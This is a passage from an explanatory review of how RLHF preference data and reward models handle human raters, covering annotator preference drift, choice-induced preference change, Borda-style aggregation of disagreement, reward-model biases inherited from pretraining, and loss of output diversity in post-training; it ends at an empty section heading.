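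To find out whether people had changed their way of deciding, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model, with a weight for each fact, to each person's choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

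If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.7. Sixty choices give a rough estimate of the weights, so the models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. But this estimation error should be about the same whether two sessions are three days apart or ten, and model stability fell slightly as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12), which suggests some real drift.

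Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure and found that the groups had changed in different ways. The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, as did the 49 with stable answers but unstable models. The 55 with unstable answers but stable models kept using many facts. The 153 who were unstable on both also kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave to each.

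People may rely on fewer facts as they rate because they are tired and want to save effort, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have started without a settled view and worked out what matters to them over as many as 300 pairs, in which case their later answers are the better record. Keswani and colleagues describe both explanations and conclude that one cannot tell from choices alone which is correct. If people did work out their views while rating, the sessions helped create the preferences they recorded.

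Everyone in the study judged pairs repeatedly over the two weeks, so there is no way to tell whether the repetition changed their decisions. People who judged pairs only on the first and last days might have changed just as much. The two measures also record how much each person's decisions changed, not whether participants moved toward a common view of who deserves a kidney.

The drift matters for anyone who trains a model on such choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person, using the Bradley-Terry assumption. The networks' error rate on unseen choices was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 percentage points.

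They also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, errors by networks trained on the first, third or fourth session rose with the number of questions since training. For networks trained on the second session, the rise fell just short of statistical significance. Constant random noise would make predictions poor from the start, but not progressively worse. However, people's answers may have become noisier as they tired of the task, which would produce the same rise without any change in what they valued.

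### Liking an answer more after choosing it

A single choice may also change the person who makes it. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked women to rate household goods, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then had them rate the goods again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by deciding it was less attractive than they had thought. If this happened to annotators, each comparison would slightly strengthen the preference it recorded.

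*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's result can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates a toaster 6 out of 10 and a radio 5 on average, but her ratings vary a little each time. The first time, she happens to rate both at 5.5. The experimenter treats them as a close pair and asks her to choose, and she probably takes the toaster because she already likes it slightly more. Her second ratings return, on average, to 6 and 5, so the toaster gains half a point and the radio loses half a point, although she likes them as much as before.

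Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings of the items they later chose and rejected still moved apart. Later researchers subtracted this baseline shift. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) and *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) each pooled experiments that controlled for this shift, and both concluded that choosing still has a small to moderate effect.

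Changes in preference caused by making a choice can last for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot, Fleming and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations before choosing between them, immediately afterwards, and two and a half to three years later. The shift in ratings was still present at the end, but only for choices people had made themselves.

Choice-blindness experiments also avoid Chen and Risen's problem, because the experimenter decides which choices to switch and the switch doesn't depend on what the participant likes. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues switched some of people's choices between faces and then showed them the same pairs again. People became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political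 Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions. People's attitudes moved toward the false answers and were still different a week later. They moved considerably further when the researchers had asked people to give arguments for the answers.

Annotation projects that ask for written reasons might therefore affect raters more than those that ask only for a choice. A rater who has to defend a marginal preference for the longer answer could develop a real taste for length. But annotators rarely see the same two texts again, and the experiments measured how people felt about the particular faces, goods, destinations or political issues they had judged. The taste would affect a reward model only if it carried over to new answers that share some quality, such as length or warmth, which these experiments did not test.

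### Answering the same questions repeatedly

Survey researchers call the effect of earlier interviews on later answers panel conditioning. They detect it by comparing people in their second or third interview with newcomers to the survey who answer the same questions at the same time. The kidney study had no such comparison. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, made one in a major American survey and found that earlier interviews had influenced answers to at least some questions.

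One explanation, from *Attitudes Over Time* (Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith, 2009), is that people reflect on a topic after an interviewer raises it and return with a firmer opinion. The paper found support for this in a British survey, where answers became more consistent after the first interview. If the same happens to raters, repeated questions would turn some of Converse's non-attitudes into attitudes. The preferences these raters recorded by the end of a project would be genuine, but they would have formed only because the raters were asked for them.

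Answering survey questions can change what people do. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, picked people at random for a survey and later measured their behaviour without relying on their own reports. In three experiments, health surveys increased the use of water treatment products or the take-up of medical insurance. In two others, surveys had no detectable effect on borrowing. The researchers suggest that a survey draws attention to things people would otherwise neglect. An annotator who checks hundreds of answers for false claims might begin to notice false claims elsewhere.

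These surveys are an imperfect guide to annotation because annotators can make hundreds of judgements in a week. Making that many could strengthen the effect, or it could become routine and lead people to think less about each one.

### Guidelines, fatigue and distressing material

Developers write guidelines to change how raters judge, and people can keep using a standard they learn this way after the task ends, as they did with adding up points in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game. Calibration, in which raters compare their answers with a reference set or with one another, also pushes them toward a common standard.

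The examples in a set of instructions can influence what workers produce. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 datasets of language tasks and found that crowd workers had reproduced patterns from the examples they were given. Those workers were writing new material rather than rating answers, and they may have copied the examples because they thought the client wanted more of the same.

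*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* gives some reason to think that raters could adopt a guideline as their own view. In this version of the ultimatum game, people first responded to offers for themselves, then learned another person's preferences about unfair splits by responding on that person's behalf, and finally responded for themselves again. The splits ranged from 90:10 in favour of one player to 90:10 in favour of the other. As the title indicates, people can learn from someone else to dislike unequal splits, including splits that benefit them. An annotator who applies a developer's guideline is also deciding on someone else's behalf. But the learning and the final test were parts of a single task, so the experiment doesn't show how long the learned preference lasts.

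Fatigue and the order of items can affect ratings within a single session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw the items, which is evidence against the assumption that comparisons are independent.

Distress could do more damage than tiredness because it may push many raters in the same direction. Rater state shift, a hypothesis from July 2026, describes this effect in people who rate answers under sustained stress or while working with disturbing material. Suppose 100 raters would normally split 70–30 in favour of a cautious answer. Random errors from tiredness would shrink the gap between the scores that the reward model learns for the two answers. But if stress makes the group warier and ten more people choose the cautious answer, the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.39. Adding more raters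 who work under the same conditions would not correct this. So far the hypothesis consists of definitions, predictions and a plan for an audit, with no data. Even if it is right, the raters might return to their usual judgements after a week off, so stress could change the dataset without lastingly changing the people.

Some content moderators, who review posts on social media, have said that the work changed what moderators believe. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix. They told him that the conspiracy videos they reviewed each day gradually led moderators to embrace fringe views. One former employee said he no longer believed the attacks of 11 September 2001 were terrorism. These are the recollections of a few people, and nobody had recorded what they believed when they started. Their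 job was also harsher than comparing chatbot answers.

None of the studies described here measured professional annotators' values when they started the job and again after months of rating. The experiments on people who knew they were training an AI and on people who judged patients used members of the public and lasted two weeks at most.

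## How a reward model turns many preferences into one score

Even if every rater has a settled preference and reports it accurately, a reward model can lose part of what the raters want. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, a single score has to represent people who disagree, and the language model inside the reward model is biased toward some answers before it is trained on any ratings.

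### Preferences that no candidate response represents

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, a religious rater still has to pick one of them. The dataset will record that this person prefers, say, the shorter of two secular replies, and recruiting more religious raters would not fix the problem.

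To see how often this might happen, the researchers compared people with models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four replies. One was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had picked the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts involved one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a worldwide survey of values: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, or economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression").

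In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced reply but varied widely in all directions. Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which values each reply expressed. In English, almost all the models' average scores were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores.

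People probably differ less than the study suggests. Each participant judged only about 14 prompts on these two contrasts, so someone choosing at random could easily score some distance from the middle. But chance does not explain why all 21 models scored on the same side. They did so less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

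When a model wrote four replies to a prompt independently, at least one reply expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably bring in other values. Asking a single model to write all four replies at once and to make them "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one type of reply in the set makes another of the same type less likely.

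They also tested whether training would pass on a known preference. GPT-4o acted as the rater, comparing replies to prompts from the PRISM dataset and always choosing the one closer to an assigned value, such as tradition. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on choices among ordinary replies, the new models expressed the assigned value barely more often than the originals, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied replies from one model, the new models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the change. It does show that a rater with a fixed goal can have almost no effect on the trained model if the replies are too alike.

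The researchers then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators began each conversation by choosing among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary Llama reply. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Raters can still express preferences only about the differences that a model produces when asked for diversity.

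### How alike the answers of different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety comes from collecting answers from several companies' models. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers measured how closely these lists matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts score near 0.

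For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word, although models from the same developer are the most likely to give identical answers.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a vocabulary, which makes them similar whatever they express. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they examined pairs that respond to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.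 These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

The models do converge, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the pairs from different requests as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

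For a preference dataset, it matters most whether the candidate answers contain different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had another model label the comparison in each answer. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a developer drew two of these answers at random, both would use a river about 72% of the time, and if they drew four, all would use one about half the time. A rater tired of river metaphors would often have no way to record that preference. Most requests probably produce more varied answers, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

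### One score for people who disagree

The reward model gives each candidate a single score, whoever is asking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they followed.

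They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry score to such data ranks responses by their average win rate:

average win rate of A = the share of raters who prefer A to B, averaged over all other responses B

The reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Training converges when each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the response with the higher actual average gets the higher score.

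The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to be drawn, and that the reward model can give any response any score. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the Borda count approximates what a real reward model learns.

The rule ignores how much people care. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them while A is worth 0. If everyone votes for the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the time, and the fitted gap is

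r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Averaged across all raters, A is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.0. A gets the higher score although B is worth more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a realistic example in which an AI assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

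The example with A and B assumes that people with a mild preference vote for it reliably. If the 60% chose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a utility difference of 1, they would pick A only 73% of the time. A would then get about 44% of all votes, and B would get the higher score. How much people care can therefore affect the score indirectly, because people who care little choose less consistently. But once a group votes for B almost every time, caring ten times as much has almost no further effect.

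With more than two responses, the score can also go against the majority. The next example is also invented, and every rater again votes for the response they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average value | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, and A also has the highest average value. But B gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A, because every rater prefers B to C. If the developer had not shown C, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other candidates the developer shows.

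Maximising average value instead isn't obviously better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and under the Borda count, caring intensely gives a person no extra weight. Comparisons also lack the information needed to calculate an average. In the two-answer example, suppose B were worth 1.1 to the 40% instead of 10. Its average value would drop to 0.44, below A's 0.6, yet every vote would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

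They also found that hidden context affected reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Raters judged some of its pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't receive the criterion used for each. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25% for one trained on both. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, and a developer could have recorded which set each rater followed.

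### What the impossibility result proves

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how much a group loses when an assistant learns from everyone's ratings through one reward model. They compare it with an assistant optimised for that group alone and measure both by the group's own reward function, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that the difference is at least

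c × ε × (1 − η) / (β² × D²)

η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features the reward model uses to describe a response, β is the weight of the penalty, and c combines the remaining constants. The guaranteed loss is larger for small and distinctive groups. It shrinks as β grows, because a heavy penalty keeps every assistant close to the reference model, whichever ratings that assistant learned from.

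The result holds only if ε is positive. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more than two, the group must be the one furthest from some other group. A moderate group between two extremes may fail this condition, which makes sense because the average may suit it well.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It proves that one reward function cannot be the best one for groups that want different things. The minimum loss it gives may be tiny, so it doesn't rule out an assistant that serves everyone acceptably. The majority also loses something, because in the example with A and B, a reward model trained only on the 60% would put A much further ahead than 0.41.

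Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, which works with numerical scores, and uses it to support the more modest claim that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. The Borda examples support this claim without Arrow's theorem, since adding up votes and adding up values produce different winners.

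A Bradley-Terry model that learns from every vote can distinguish full agreement from an even split, because the gap between two responses' scores is zero for an even split and large for full agreement. Gârbacea also writes that a reward model trained on combined ratings cannot make this distinction, which is too strong a claim for this kind of model.

### How much of the disagreement is error

The best defence of a single score is that raters often disagree by mistake. Suppose one answer is correct and each rater recognises it 70% of the time. The majority of five independent raters will be right 84% of the time, so discarding the minority's votes improves the data. In a related result, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks responses by average value if individual departures from that average behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

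The defence fails if people disagree because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal when a task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to separate because, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out, the sources of disagreement interact. For example, different groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently.

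In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They found opposing preferences in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and in 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

These percentages alone don't show that people want different things. If all four raters shared a preference but each picked the wrong answer 12% of the time by accident, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues found instability of a similar size, so an error rate of 12% is quite possible.

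What the raters disagreed about is better evidence. Three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and marked the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The answers use different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The request can be read in more than one way | 20% | 22% |
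| A matter of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| The answers assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| At least one answer contains an error | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, raters also often split over whether and how an assistant should refuse a request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style or an unclear request influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most of these reflect individual preferences. However, they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a distracted rater who chooses inconsistently may appear to have a taste for longer or shorter answers. To show that a difference in taste is systematic, a researcher would have to find that the same people lean the same way across many pairs.

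Pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers are harder to explain as accidents. They made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, a strong preference meant that a rater scored one answer at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

The defence therefore works well when raters disagree because some of them missed a false claim in one answer, since the majority is then a sensible guide. It works badly when half the raters want a short reply and half want a long one, because neither half has made a mistake.

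Developers often make the problem worse by reducing several votes to one majority label before training. In the population that splits 60 to 40 in favour of A, a majority of five raters will choose A 68% of the time. Training on only the majority labels raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.77, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from contested pairs. They trained one type of model to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores directly. The average difference between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when raters had agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most had called it a tie, 1.22 when the pair was contested, and 1.34 when it was most strongly contested. The researchers describe the model's behaviour on contested pairs as similar to its behaviour on agreed ones. The contested figure of 1.22 is only halfway between the figures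 for ties and agreed pairs, but the difference of 1.34 on the pairs where raters were most firmly opposed should have been near zero.

Training on every individual vote made the scores less decisive overall, but the researchers report that it did not solve the problem. This is probably because the reward model has only a few votes on each pair and relies on patterns across the whole dataset. If raters usually prefer more detail, the model will score the more detailed answer higher even on a pair that divided its raters.

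Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 25 ratings per item, far more than most datasets have. Scores from six leading reward models matched people's average ratings less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when all the answers have nearly the same average rating, small chance differences put them in an order that no reward model could predict well.

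### Opinions that the ratings did not supply

A reward model also scores answers on subjects its raters never discussed. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions these scores resemble. Seven public reward models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the poll, and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

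How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by how closely they were matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Gârbacea summarises earlier research that found language models closer to liberal, educated and Western populations, so reward models don't simply repeat that pattern.

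Elle's method may explain part of this. If a reward model gives the possible answers to a question similar scores, the method turns them into nearly equal percentages. Those percentages will look most like the answers of evenly divided groups and least like those of groups with firm views. People with more extreme political ideologies did rank among the worst matches. Several models could therefore produce the same order of groups because their scores are close together.

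Elle's comparison also cannot show where the opinions came from, because the seven models differed in both their ratings and their underlying language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored a large set of single words as replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers used lists from psychology to sort the words into those about agency, which concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and those about communion, which concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

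Llama-based models ranked words about agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about communion higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. In earlier work, the same team examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

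Before Llama and Gemma are trained as reward models, the same split already appears in how likely they are to produce these words. It appears even in the versions trained only on large amounts of text, so the preference data can't be its source.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical ratings and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped closing. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000. HH-RLHF is larger than that, so a dataset of its size might be enough to largely remove this one difference between these two small models.

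Other gaps persisted through training. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further toward communion than Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. A large gap also remained between an outside team's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

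The ratings probably leave these leanings in place because they contain little information about them. Raters mostly compare answers to practical requests, and few comparisons give a reason to score "love" above "freedom" or the reverse. One-word answers are also an unusual test because assistants rarely give them. However, the team's earlier work found similar patterns in replies of up to nine tokens (words or word fragments).

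## How optimising against the score narrows what models say

Optimising against a reward model can produce an assistant that gives the majority's answer almost every time, even if the reward model accurately records how a population is divided. The assistant's mix of answers depends on the gap between their scores, the reference model's mix, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

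### What training does with a 60–40 split

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and 60 of 100 raters prefer A. Let π(A) be the probability that the assistant gives A, and ref(A) the probability that the reference model does. Training then maximises

π(A) × [r(A) − β ln(π(A)/ref(A))] + π(B) × [r(B) − β ln(π(B)/ref(B))]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from B to A no longer raises the total. Each extra bit of probability on A adds r(A) − β ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − β, and the same expression for B gives the loss from taking that bit away from B. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

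π(A)/π(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

With more than two answers, this condition holds for every pair, so each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B, here 60/40, or 1.5. The assistant's odds of giving A rather than B are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

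| Raters who prefer A | Reference model gives A | β | Optimal assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 60% | 80% | 1 | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 1 | 27% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 51% | 50% | 0.01 | 98% |

The output matches the raters' preferences only in the top row, where the reference model is even and β is 1. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at a β of 0.1 the optimal assistant gives it 99.9999% of the time. These powers apply only if the scores keep the scale on which the reward model learned them.

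Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model can distort the output even when β is 1. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the assistant virtually disregards a minority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, but the reference model gives it 80% of the time. No value of β can bring the output down to 60%, because even an infinitely strong penalty leaves it at 80%. The distortion can also go against the majority. If the reference model gives A only 1% of the time, A ends up at about 1.5% when β is 1.

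Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities under the reference model. One answer often had close to 100% of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability shrinks with every additional word.

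If so, the result is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. An opinion can be worded in thousands of ways, and its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. A reference model could assign one text a million times the probability of another and still express the opinions in the two texts equally often. But if it favours one opinion overall, the penalty helps to preserve that leaning. The leanings that Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced to a base model's original training can therefore reach the assistant through both the reward model's scores and the reference model.

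The formula describes ideal training run to completion, and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but the target stays the same.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying the majority's preference can help when raters disagree because some are mistaken, since it removes errors as a majority vote does. Xiao and colleagues want output to match the split in raters' preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. But the same β normally applies to every prompt, whether raters disagree about a fact or about how blunt a friend should be.

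### How much variety post-training removes

Early measurements fit this account. According to Xiao and colleagues, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often put over 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion. Another 2023 study, by Kirk and colleagues, found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Companies have since replaced the models in those studies and changed how they train new ones.

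Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage. They used the versions with 7 billion parameters and collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. Like Jiang and colleagues, they compared the answers by meaning, and they measured variety as the average distance between answers.

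Olmo 3 has three lines of models. Think models reason at length before replying, and Instruct models reply directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

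| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before any preference training. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, which probably explains why its answers became so alike. Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources and had more variety left for DPO to remove. The 23-point drop is evidence of what preference training can do to a varied model, but it doesn't measure the influence of human raters, because a GPT model judged some of the comparisons used for Instruct's DPO.

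Supervised fine-tuning still affects what happens to preferences, because the model it produces normally serves as the reference model. If fine-tuning has already made one answer dominant, the penalised optimum is skewed towards that answer, which is the problem Xiao and colleagues describe.

RL-Zero, whose training had no comparable stage of imitation, kept its variety but was far less capable. It solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Olmo's reinforcement learning also has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and without that penalty the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Variety may have survived because a program that checks a mathematical result can give many different solutions the same top score. Instruct still lost 37% of the base model's variety through reinforcement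 learning on those school problems.

On story prompts, the final Think model used a wider vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much closer in meaning to one another. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. A reader who sees one story gets a better one, and the loss of variety appears only when many people ask for stories.

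On questions from the PRISM dataset, which include contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can show this narrowing but not which perspectives disappeared.

### When a model can no longer express the other view

A narrow default would matter less if users could always get a different kind of answer by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether preference training also damages a model's ability to give such answers on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural contrast such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six contrasts, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) toward each side.

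With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At first they could still answer from the opposite side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when told to take the opposite side, including on topics absent from the training data. RLHF and DPO had the same effect, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model made the effect stronger after the same number of steps.

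A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it refuses or because it no longer recognises which answer fits. To tell these apart, the researchers described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Models that could not be steered usually failed this test as well. When the researchers trained the most affected Llama models on recognition questions alone, both recognition and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their default. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice at a similar task.

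Unless the researchers deliberately added disagreement, every preference label favoured the trained side, so it makes sense that the models took that side nearly 100% of the time by default. The labels gave no reason for the models to lose the ability to express the other side on request, but the experiment shows that strong one-sided training can cause this loss. The models kept the ability longer in free-form answers than in multiple choice, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. The experiment doesn't show how far the loss has gone in commercial assistants, whose training mixes many goals.

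### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

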